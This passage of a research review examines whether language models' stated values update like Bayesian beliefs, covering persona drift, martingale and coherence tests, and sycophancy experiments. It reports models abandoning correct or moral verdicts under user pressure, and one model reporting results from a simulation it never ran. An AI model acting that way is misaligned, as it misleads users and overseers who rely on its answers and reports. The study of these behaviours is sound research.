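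When Dongre and colleagues restated the goal partway through the conversation, the divergence fell, and Llama's estimated balance dropped to 17.6. Either the original instruction had lost some of its influence, or the model took the repetition as a sign that the user cared about the goal.

Under Bayesian updating, a model's answers should level off once it assigns nearly all probability to one speaker, or if later turns only repeat earlier ones. An answer that settles halfway while new, independent evidence keeps arriving would conflict with simple accumulation of evidence.

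A learner that forgets would settle in this way. Suppose the model that starts with a 1% probability of a ruthless speaker, and gains 0.47 in log-odds from each example, also loses a fixed fraction *k* of its accumulated evidence before each new example. The total then approaches 0.47/*k*. If a tenth fades each time, the limit is 4.7 and the probability levels off at about 53%. If a fifth fades, it levels off at about 10%. Without forgetting, it would pass 90% by the fifteenth example.

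Forgetting can be correct when speakers sometimes change their views, because Bayes' rule then gives something close to this formula. But a long conversation can't build up a lasting view in a model that follows the formula. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message largely determines a model's distance from the Assistant, which suggests a short memory of this kind.

### Agents that never took on their values

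Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested stability over a series of conversations. They built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a biography, a style of arguing and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The personas argued in pairs about subjects such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. Each persona had about six conversations, and the software gave it a summary of its earlier ones.

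Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified the values each persona expressed. By the stricter of two criteria, only 1.9% of personas drifted when GPT-4o played them, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma 4 E4B. These low rates are weak evidence of resistance to argument, because only 44.2%, 44.6% and 32.1% of the personas, respectively, expressed the values the researchers had assigned them in their first two conversations. In many cases, the values that stayed stable came from the model's own way of playing the persona.

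The design also favoured stability. The software repeated the persona's description in every conversation, much like the reminders that reduced drift in Dongre and colleagues' experiments. Each persona had instructions to consider whether it wanted to persuade the other person to adopt its own values. The researchers also compared the first two conversations with the complete history, which included those two, so the earlier conversations could easily mask a change that came only in the last one.

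The models' failure to take on the assigned values suggests that they were not inferring the character well. If a description says that a woman is strongly traditional, her age, job and country add little information about how traditional she is. Yet when Atif and colleagues left out such details for a group of 82 personas, the share that expressed their assigned values rose from 44.2% to 71.0% for GPT-4o and from 44.6% to 68.3% for Gemini. Stereotypes about a person's background had apparently overridden a direct statement of her values. But part of the improvement may come from the choice of personas. The smaller group covered all combinations of values evenly, so it probably contained fewer of the moderates, whom models played least accurately.

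### Shifts that reverse

A stronger challenge to accumulation comes from conversations in which the values move back while the pressure continues. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user and another the assistant for ten turns. The conversations involved conflicts between two respectable values, such as independence and security, or concern for everyone's welfare (universalism) and personal power. The researchers pushed the user, the assistant or both towards one side, using instructions for the user and either instructions or activation steering for the assistant.

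To track the assistant's values, the researchers trained a probe on three collections of texts that people had labelled with the values each text expressed. After each turn, they used the probe to score the assistant's activations and took the difference between the scores for the two competing values. The probe's scores had a correlation of only about 0.65 with the labels. The probe also responds to the values that a text expresses, which may differ from those a model would state if asked.

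Without any pressure, all three models leaned towards universalism over power and towards independence over security. When user and assistant pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched this initial leaning usually prevailed. Under Bayesian updating, the prior would be expected to decide such cases, but a model that simply had a strong default would behave the same way.

The cases in which the user and the system prompt pushed the same way are more informative. When both favoured power, Llama 3.1 70B moved back towards universalism by 0.94 on the probe's standardised scale between the first turn and the last, but it hardly moved without pressure (−0.01). Llama 3.1 8B moved back by 1.15, compared with 0.51 without pressure. The results were similar when both favoured security. Qwen3-14B drifted considerably even without pressure, which makes its results harder to interpret.

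If every turn added evidence for power, the model's answers could level off but shouldn't reverse. A prior can't explain a reversal, because under Bayes' rule it counts once, at the start, and doesn't regain strength later. The weights that produce a trained default affect every answer, so that default could return as the opening instruction fades. Activation steering also acts on every answer, and its effects reversed less, although the replies lost coherence in some conversations.

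Another possible explanation, and a more ordinary one, is that once both parties agree, they soon have nothing left to argue about. The conversation may then turn to practical details that express less of either value, and the probe would register this as a return towards the default. Liscio and colleagues also used models from 2024 and 2025 as assistants, with a simulated user.

An experimenter could test whether an argument's effect on a model fades by repeating the first argument word for word late in the conversation. The model's answer should shift again only if the effect had partly faded, provided the repetition comes from a neutral source and doesn't sound like a demand for agreement.

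## Do models' updates obey the rules of probability?

Bayesian curves fit many models' answers well, but copying, averaging or a change in preferences can produce the same curves. Some researchers therefore test whether a model's probabilities obey rules that every Bayesian must follow, whatever their prior. Most of these tests use coins, games or factual questions, because researchers can calculate the right answers. One study ran such a test on questions about values, and the models failed.

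### Why a rational credence has no foreseeable drift

The martingale property, the rule against foreseeable drift, follows from the definition of conditional probability. Suppose that exactly one of several pieces of evidence, *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, will arrive. If *e*₁ arrives, a Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis *H* becomes *P*(*H* | *e*₁) = *P*(*H* and *e*₁)/*P*(*e*₁). Her expected future probability is the average of these values, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of evidence is:

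*P*(*e*₁) × *P*(*H* | *e*₁) + *P*(*e*₂) × *P*(*H* | *e*₂) + … = *P*(*H* and *e*₁) + *P*(*H* and *e*₂) + … = *P*(*H*)

The last step holds because if *H* is true, it is true together with exactly one of the pieces of evidence.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a street show being safe, and a 50% probability each to a favourable and an unfavourable inspector's report. A favourable report would raise its probability that the show is safe to 80%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 50%. Its expected future probability is therefore 65%, not its current 60%, which breaks the rule. To obey the rule, its probability would have to fall to 40% after an unfavourable report.

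Researchers can run this test on a language model without supplying any evidence, because the model can write the evidence itself. Suppose a model gives heads a 60% probability on a coin toss. If it then writes "heads", it gives heads a 75% probability on the second toss, and if it writes "tails", 50%. Its average prediction for the second toss is therefore 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65%. The model has received no outside evidence, so the average should still be 60%.

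The rule that order shouldn't matter when it carries no information is stricter. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a series of predictions follows this rule only if it matches those of some Bayesian who is uncertain about a fixed hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias. Predictions that don't depend on order never drift, so drift is enough to show that a model isn't this kind of Bayesian. Passing both tests shows much less, because a model that predicted 60% heads whatever it read would pass them without learning anything.

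### Coin tosses

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. They showed each model 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, and let it continue the series. Over 25 more tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Departures were more common over 100 more tosses. Most models also failed when continuing a series of random numbers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when continuing a list of invented patients. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

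A long series is a harsh test, as they acknowledge, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each toss, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. But the failures with numbers and patients came in series of only 50 and 40 items, so accumulated errors are a less convincing explanation for them.

A year later, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. All the models they tested favoured heads before seeing any tosses. When told how often a coin landed heads, models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the coin always landed on the same side. Showing the models actual tosses had more effect than describing the coin's bias. Three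 tosses brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although even a hundred did not remove the error.

The researchers tested the updating itself with a series of 100 tosses in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models' predictions didn't match those of a Bayesian who assumed a fixed bias. They came much closer to a rule that multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a factor *γ*, slightly below 1, before adding each new toss. With *γ* = 0.9, for example, all the tosses together never count for more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 tosses. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

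This is generous to the models, because a statement about a coin's bias is also evidence, and a model that ignores it has failed to update, however good or bad its prior was. The models' discounting of old tosses is harder to judge, because the coin in this experiment did change, and a Bayesian who allowed for that possibility would also give old tosses less weight. But if a model applies the same discount to a coin that doesn't change, its predictions depend on the order of the tosses. Li and colleagues' coin records suggest that models do this, since a line break alone changed how much the old tosses counted.

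### Whether evidence moves a model far enough

Researchers can also check a model's updates against its own probabilities, which allows them to use ordinary sentences. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, gave models statements such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and evidence such as "I prefer reading social observers". For two authors *A* and *B* and a piece of evidence *x*, they calculated

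expected update = log [*P*(*x* | *A*)/*P*(*x* | *B*)]

observed update = log [*P*(*A* | *x*)/*P*(*B* | *x*)] − log [*P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*)]

Suppose a model assigns the remark about social observers four times as much probability after a statement of love for Austen as after one for Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule, the expected update is log 4, or 1.39. If the remark moves the model's odds of Austen against Shakespeare from 1:2 to 1:1, the observed update is log 2, or 0.69, half the expected update.

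Next-word prediction doesn't guarantee that the two updates will agree. The expected update comes from texts in which the author precedes the remark, and the observed update comes from texts in which the author follows it. A model can assign inconsistent probabilities to these two kinds of text.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates. It would be 1 if the observed updates were exactly proportional to the expected ones and about 0 if they were unrelated. Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 cases from ten categories, including novelists. The slope in the table shows how much the observed update grows for each unit of expected update.

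| Model family | Weights (billions) | Updates in the right direction | Coherence coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 64% | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 68% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 74% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 75% | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 74% | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 76% | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Larger models scored higher, and across all the models tested the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of weights. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't penalise a model for updating too little. A model that always updated by a tenth of the correct amount would score a perfect 1. In this table every slope is below a half, and even the best model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slopes, so the real shortfall may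 be smaller.

These items are closer to stated values than coins are, because the model has to infer one of a speaker's preferences from another. They test the model's belief about who is speaking. But the study covered only models without post-training, so its results may not apply to the Assistant. *BASIL*, a framework from the same year, also compares a model's updates with its own priors, to measure sycophancy.

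### Internal and stated beliefs in games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tracked the coefficient over the course of a game. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games in which something about the other players was hidden. In the simplest game, both players repeatedly chose A or B, and the model had to work out which of two types of opponent it was facing. After each round, they asked the model for its belief and also estimated it with a probe trained to predict the opponent's type from the model's activations. They knew how each type played, so they could compare the model's updates with the correct ones instead of ones calculated from its own likelihoods.

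In the early rounds, the internal updates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but both followed it less closely as the games went on. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its starting value by the tenth round of the A-or-B game, and by the third turn of both a form of poker and a game about finding an impostor. Llama's internal updates were about the right size at first but later became too small.

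Sobotka and colleagues found that the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from the model's activations, much as people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best. The updates could also shrink because the model tracks the share of A moves instead of their number. Under Bayes' rule, another A should add as much to the log-odds in round 20 as in round 2. But one more A can raise the share by up to 33 percentage points after two moves, and by less than 5 after twenty.

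It is unclear how much the models relied on these internal beliefs. The researchers trained the probe to predict the truth, so it picks up any information about the opponent that a simple formula can extract, whether or not the model uses it. When they pushed the activations in the probe's direction in the A-or-B game, the model's play moved towards the intended strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers use "belief" in the game-theoretic sense, which can differ from the philosophical one. On the common view that beliefs guide action, the weak effect of pushing the activations is evidence against treating the probe's output as the model's belief.

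### Asking again and reasoning first

If a model receives no new evidence, its average credence should stay the same. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a single text, so each answer became context for the next. In an example with Llama, the probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the researchers first inserted a few answers from separate conversations, or fine-tuned the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

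Kim and colleagues suggest that the model reaches its true belief only after this initial period. Their accuracy figures fit poorly with that idea. Llama was right 78% of the time when asked common-sense questions directly. The estimate from its long series of answers was right only 50% of the time without inserted answers, and 78% of the time with five inserted answers. So a credence can stabilize and still be less accurate than the one the model started with. Kim and colleagues also stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

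In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first tested a more basic kind of coherence. If someone gives 60% to rain and 50% to no rain, a bookmaker can sell her two bets that each pay £1 if they win, one on rain for 60p and one on no rain for 50p. She pays £1.10 and collects £1 whatever the weather. Bets that guarantee a loss like this are called a Dutch book, and they are possible only when a person's probabilities break the basic rules. The researchers asked three models about future events and tested three of these rules: the probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 1, a broad event must be at least as probable as a narrower one within it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

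When the related questions were in separate conversations, violation rates were above 50% for almost every model and rule. When the questions were in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30 cases. The earlier answers were now in the context, so the model could make its later answers consistent with them.

Filbry and colleagues then compared models' updates with a Bayesian reference in two tasks. In one, a game of 20 Questions about animals, they calculated the reference from the model's own likelihoods. In the other, the model had to identify invented proteins from experiments with stated probabilities. Without reasoning, none of the five models updated accurately. By the end, their probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal learner who chose her own questions or experiments.

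Reasoning narrowed the gap considerably. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal learner on the simpler protein tasks and remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. On harder protein tasks, which have no exact formula, Gemini correctly identified simulation as the method needed, but sometimes reported results from a simulation it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a real simulation and came close to the ideal.

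These models can evidently do Bayesian calculations, but that doesn't show that their own beliefs change in the same way. A statistics student can work out what someone with a given prior should conclude about imaginary proteins without changing her own opinions. The protein task also states the probabilities needed for the calculation, while a moral argument doesn't.

### Why the studies disagree

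Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over the order of the evidence. Suppose the right prediction for heads after six heads and four tails is 60%, but a model predicts 64% if the last toss was heads and 54% if it was tails. Six in ten of the possible orderings end in heads, so the model's average prediction is exactly 60%. Researchers who average over orderings will therefore conclude that the model is perfectly Bayesian, and miss the violation they would find by comparing orderings that end differently.

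Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that order effects do not simply refute the Bayesian account, and propose measuring how much these effects reduce predictive accuracy. In their tests, models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to those of a learner who just copies the observed frequencies. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a chatbot user has one conversation, in one order. Bigelow and colleagues averaged 100 random sequences of persona examples for each point on their curves, so order effects could have cancelled out.

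Results also depend on the type of evidence, with the more favourable ones coming mainly from coins and from problems with stated probabilities. In natural language, researchers seldom know how strong the evidence is, so they often have to use the model's own likelihoods. A model can then be coherent but badly mistaken. For example, a model that had wrongly learned that Austen's admirers dislike social observation would pass Imran and colleagues' test by becoming less confident in Austen after the remark.

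The studies also measure different things. A model's next-word probabilities, its activations, and the percentage it states with or without reasoning can each give a different result for the same evidence. Most experiments on persona examples used next-word probabilities without reasoning, the condition in which Filbry and colleagues' models updated poorly.

### Tests on value questions

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied a martingale test to value questions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Six models reasoned about each question step by step. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly it supported the opinion at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

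change in credence = *M* × earlier credence + constant

For a Bayesian, *M* should be zero, because her present credence doesn't predict which way she will move. A positive *M* means the model tends to move further towards the side it already favours, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With *M* = 0.1, two credences that start 30 points apart are 33 points apart after one step and 40 after three.

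On the value questions, *M* was significantly above zero for every model and every set of instructions, and averaged 0.103. It averaged 0.086 for decisions on whether to accept scientific papers and 0.037 for forecasts of events. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average on the value questions only from 0.100 to 0.095. When two copies of a model debated instead, *M* was significantly above zero in 4 of 18 cases.

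Random errors in the scores can't easily explain the positive results. If the judge scores the earlier credence too high, the next score will usually be lower, which pushes *M* below zero. But a systematic error could explain them. A model may state a view vaguely at first and more plainly later, and the judge would score this as growing confidence. Human ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, but people might misjudge the vague sentence in the same way.

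The study also gave the models no outside evidence while they reasoned, so it tests how they develop a view, not how they respond to someone else's argument. Entrenchment also appeared in forecasts, which are plainly about matters of fact, so failing the test doesn't show that stated values are desires.

An order-swap test would address the question more directly. An experimenter could ask a model how probable it is that a baker's assistant does wrong by taking unsold bread home, and supply six short notes from different people, three on each side. She would present the notes in several orders, repeating each order in separate conversations. If the answers varied more between orders than between repeats of the same order, the model would be weighting the notes by their position. She would also have to check that removing a note changes the answer, since a model that ignored all six would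 also be unaffected by their order.

For a martingale test, she could tell the model that an ethics teacher, whom it has reason to trust, is about to give a verdict on the bread. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability that the act is wrong and a 70% probability that the teacher will say so. She then reveals the verdict "wrong" in some conversations and "not wrong" in others. If "wrong" raises the model's figure to 72% and "not wrong" lowers it to 50%, its expected credence is 0.7 × 72% + 0.3 × 50% = 65.4%, a foreseeable rise of more than 5 points. For the expected credence to stay at 60%, as the rule requires, the model's figure would have to fall to 32% after "not wrong".

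Each test needs a factual version to compare with the moral one, such as asking whether the assistant's contract allows him to take the bread. A model that failed both versions equally would just be bad at reasoning about probability. If it passed the factual version but failed the moral one, that would be evidence that its stated values don't shift the way its beliefs do.

### People break these rules too

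A defender of the belief reading can reply that people are incoherent too. They often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one it implies, and they look for evidence that favours what they already think. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Zhu and Griffiths in which language models misjudge probabilities much as people do. Filbry and colleagues cite Simon Goldstein's argument that probabilities sampled in words rule out ideal rationality. Few people would meet that standard either, and we still say they have beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which examines the link between the probabilities models state and the choices they make, also allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent.

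The reply shows that a system can break these rules and still have beliefs, but it weakens the Bayesian account it was meant to protect. If incoherent updates still count as belief updates, then shifting "the way beliefs do" can't just mean following Bayes' rule, and a good Bayesian fit isn't what makes a shift belief-like. A defender also can't count every fit as evidence of belief while excusing every violation as human-like error.

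How people respond when someone points out an inconsistency may be a better guide to whether they are expressing beliefs or desires. A woman who hears that she has given 60% to rain and 50% to no rain will usually admit a mistake and change one of the figures. If she wants both to stay in bed and to catch the early train, she has to choose, but she hasn't made a mistake. An experimenter could show a model two of its own moral verdicts that cannot both be right, without hinting at which one the experimenter prefers. If the model withdrew one and gave a reason that also changed its answers to similar cases, it would be treating the verdicts as beliefs. If it kept both and described them as competing wishes, that would suggest they are more like desires. If it dropped whichever verdict the experimenter questioned, it would probably only be complying.

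## Do shifts track the strength of the evidence or the pressure to agree?

A model that drops a verdict as soon as someone questions it may only be complying, or it may be treating the objection as evidence, since people who object are sometimes right. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the quality of the evidence independently of what the user seems to want. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) did this with factual questions in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that sycophancy on questions of fact is mostly ordinary updating in which the model gives the user's word too much weight, rather than approval-seeking learned in training, which is the usual explanation.

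### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and put them to two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). Questions that a model answered correctly were kept, and a sentence was added endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The sentence presented the claim as the user's own belief or attributed it to a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool.

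Every kind of source sometimes led models to adopt the wrong answer. Credible sources did so far more often than the user, and the user somewhat more often than a friend or stranger. Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

Adopting a false answer can be reasonable here, because the model doesn't know which answer is correct. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model assigns a 90% probability to its own answer and 5% to the suggested one. The odds of the suggestion against its own answer are then 1 to 18. If the source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/(0.1/9) = 81. The odds become 4.5 to 1, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the odds become 1 to 2, so the model should keep its answer.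 Shapira and colleagues claim only that a source's influence grows with its apparent reliability, not that models follow this calculation.

Most of these claims appeared in the user's own message, and a user who mentions that a professor favours B may seem to favour B herself. The researchers therefore had the user and the source endorse different wrong options. When models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. If pressure to agree with the user had been the main influence, they would have sided with the user more often.

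### Hiding the answer from the user

If models shift their answers to please the user, they would probably shift less when the user won't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect on the answers in both cases. The models understood the difference, because they used it correctly in a separate task where one choice earned points only if the user received the reply.

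This is good evidence against a goal of pleasing whoever is watching, but weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreement, which may persist when the user can't see the answer. Both sets of instructions also stated that only factual correctness counted towards the score, so the models had less reason to please the user even when she could see the answer.

### Models that resist users also resist good sources

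A model that could distinguish good evidence from insistence would accept corrections from credible sources even if it resisted users. To test this, the researchers added questions that the model had initially answered wrong, with the user or a credible source suggesting the right answer. When right and wrong suggestions were equally common, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the credible source's. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively.

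Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the credible corrections. The odds of switching were about 1.4 times as high with a credible source as with the user for Opus, and about 14 times as high for Sonnet. So Sonnet distinguished more sharply between weak and strong support, although it gave in to weak support far too often. Opus may have been more confident in its first answers, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge could explain the differences between models.

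They therefore also compared each model with itself before and after measures to reduce sycophancy. These were two system prompts and, for two open-weight models, activation steering. With these measures, models adopted suggestions less often, both from the user and from credible sources. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones, although each figure comes from only a few models and measures. One prompt told the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. The user also reported what the professor had said, so a model could reasonably treat the professor's claim as a hypothesis too.

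### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given in to an unsupported user. They estimated how removing a weight *w* would change the loss *ℓ*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of giving in:

predicted change in loss = −*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*

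A large positive value means the model would be less likely to give in without that weight. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained (about one in ten million of all weights). The table shows how often each model then changed a correct answer, and the effect of a system prompt that told the model to consider whether the user's claims were correct before agreeing.

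| What the user does | Llama | Llama, pruned | Llama, prompted | Qwen | Qwen, pruned | Qwen, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a belief or a doubt | 57.4% | 37.5% | 21.8% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 48.3% |
| Expresses a wish | 57.7% | 38.7% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Objects to the model's answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 14.8% | 31.9% |
| Objects and gives a vague reason | 89.7% | 55.4% | 79.2% | 72.1% | 45.5% | 70.1% |

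Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Targeted pruning left performance on general tests about the same, and the models could still learn made-up labels from examples. But they also responded less to credible sources. When a reliable source gave Llama the right answer, that answer's log-odds rose by 6.14 before pruning but only 2.86 afterwards. When the user suggested the same answer, they rose by 5.91 before pruning and 2.95 afterwards.

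Repeating the search with credible sources in place of users found 39% of the weights from the original search in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original search with new examples found 85% and 70% of them, while a search based on plain factual recall found about 1%. Some of the same weights therefore support both deferring to users and updating on sources.

This doesn't prove the two behaviours have the same purpose. A power cut stops both the lifts and the lights in a building, although they do different jobs. Post-training could have taught a model to please users by strengthening a process it already used for updating. In Llama, some of the shared weights may also just copy the option named in the message. Pruning reduced a claim's effect by 35% to 53% when the claim named an option, but by 11% to 17% when it only cast doubt on the model's answer. Qwen showed no such gap.

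The original shifts also show that the smaller models weighed evidence poorly. A user's unsupported claim raised the log-odds of a wrong answer in Llama by 5.59 on average, compared with 6.49 for a reliable source. On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time justifies an increase of only about 3.3, if its errors are spread evenly, so Llama gave the user's claim more weight than even that source deserves.

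### Separating the user's opinion from its value as evidence

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured the user's special influence on models in three tasks that involve uncertainty: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and predicting whether people would find a behaviour socially acceptable. In one moral case, Anna skips her friend Stacy's wedding because it is too far away. The evidence in her favour is that she supports three children and can't take any more days off work.

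Each model gave a probability after seeing the evidence alone, after reading that a named stranger believed the action was moral because of that evidence, and after reading that the user believed it. A stranger's opinion may itself be evidence, so Atwell and colleagues measure sycophancy as the extra shift when the belief is the user's instead of the stranger's. In log-odds, this extra shift was 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Shifts of these sizes would move a probability of 50% to 76%, 65% and 52%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.32 for the stranger and only 0.08 more for the user, so most of its shift didn't depend on the belief being the user's.

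These figures pool the three tasks, and the effect on moral judgements alone may differ. The extra shift may also be partly reasonable, because a user who describes a case might know more about it than a stranger does.

To judge whether a shift was too large, Atwell and colleagues also asked each model how likely the evidence would be if the action were moral and if it weren't. Suppose a model initially gives a 40% probability that the action is moral, then estimates those two likelihoods at 30% and 10%. The evidence is three times as likely if the action is moral, so the probability should rise to 67%. If it rises to 75% after the evidence and 80% after the user agrees, the model had already over-updated, and the user's opinion increases its error from 8 points to 13. If the probability instead rises to 55% and then 62%, the model had under-updated, and the user's opinion reduces its error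 from 12 points to 5.

The study found this pattern in almost every model. However, the increase in error among over-updaters is guaranteed, because the researchers counted only cases in which the user's opinion had pushed the figure up, and moving further past a target always increases the error. The decrease among under-updaters is more informative. It shows that deference can make a model look more rational by accident, so a coherence test can miss the deference.

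Training Llama 3.2 1B on its own most coherent answers reduced the extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a stranger rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had mainly learned to treat the user and the stranger alike.

### What a reliable source on values would be

It is unclear how much of this applies to values. Shapira and colleagues also tested whether their pruned models would reverse verdicts on personal disputes under pressure. After pruning, Llama reversed 28% of its "not at fault" verdicts, down from 33%, and Qwen reversed 52%, down from 54%. Removing weights that support factual sycophancy therefore had little effect on how often the models reversed moral verdicts. The researchers suggest that "sycophancy" may cover several unrelated behaviours.

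It is also harder to judge how reliable a source is on moral questions. A source can be scored as 90% accurate on exam questions because they have an answer key, but morality has no agreed answer key. An adviser can still be reliable about the facts behind a moral verdict, such as how often crowds get hurt at unlicensed shows. She may also have no stake in the outcome, or have spent longer thinking about similar cases.

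An experimenter could define an adviser's reliability by the model's own standards. Suppose a model judges 20 cases and then learns that one adviser independently agreed with it on 18 of them and another on 10. It now gives a 70% probability that keeping a lost umbrella is wrong, and one of the advisers disagrees. If the model treats past agreement as a measure of accuracy, disagreement from the first adviser should divide the odds by nine and lower the probability to 21%, while disagreement from the second should leave it at 70%.

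If models deferred to moral advisers in proportion to their reliability, their stated values would resemble beliefs more than tastes. A man who hates olives doesn't start to enjoy them because experts agree that they are delicious. Many philosophers find it odd to adopt a moral view purely on someone's word, as when a woman gives up meat because a friend told her it is wrong, but can't say why it is. Some conclude that moral judgements aren't ordinary beliefs, while others think she has a belief but doesn't understand why it is true. People do defer in this way, though. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people whether or not it came with an argument.

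In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models that leading ethicists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford had reached a consensus. This reversed nearly all of the models' judgements, however stable their reasoning had been. The strength of the evidence is unlikely to explain the reversals, because anyone can claim expert support in a chat and the supposed consensus could be as vague as a call for "a nuanced approach". The message also asked how, not whether, the model would revise its judgement. Some models are less easily swayed by authority. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, citing respected leaders changed Claude's choices less often than any other technique.

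### Disagreement without new evidence

*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* tested whether models change their moral judgments when a user disagrees without giving a reason. Thirteen models judged whether the behaviour in a picture was morally wrong, then judged the same picture again after the user disagreed. On the two image collections tested, open-source models reversed an average of 33.5% and 42.9% of their verdicts, and commercial models reversed 7.3% and 16.4%.

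A model that treats disagreement as weak evidence should change its mind more often when it is unsure, and it will usually be less sure of its wrong verdicts than its right ones. Qwen-VL-Max fits this pattern. Judged by the first collection's labels, it corrected 50% of its wrong verdicts and abandoned only 17% of its right ones. InternVL3.5-38B corrected 72% of its wrong verdicts but also abandoned 61% of its right ones, so it changed its mind after an objection almost regardless of whether it had been right.

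On the same pictures, InternVL reversed about 82% of its "not morally wrong" verdicts but only about 10% of its "morally wrong" ones, although the user had objected to both, so it was not simply agreeing with the user either. The objections may have made it more cautious, or it may have favoured the letter B, which stood for "morally wrong" throughout. One small model answered B to 99.9% of the pictures in the second round. The low reversal rates of some models can also mislead, because they leave out undecided answers. GPT-4o reversed only 2.5% of its verdicts on this collection, but its share of undecided answers rose from 22% to 45%. That is still a shift, though becoming undecided may be a reasonable response to an objection.

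### How good the argument is

The quality of moral arguments is harder to vary than their source. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-4o wrote arguments for different positions in advance, all from the same request for persuasive arguments. Models then faced coalitions that ranged from full support to unanimous opposition, so the design tests the effect of how many others agree or disagree more than the effect of argument quality. An experimenter could instead pair a sound argument with a copy of the same length and tone in which one premise is plainly false. A model that responds to reasons should shift less after reading the flawed copy.

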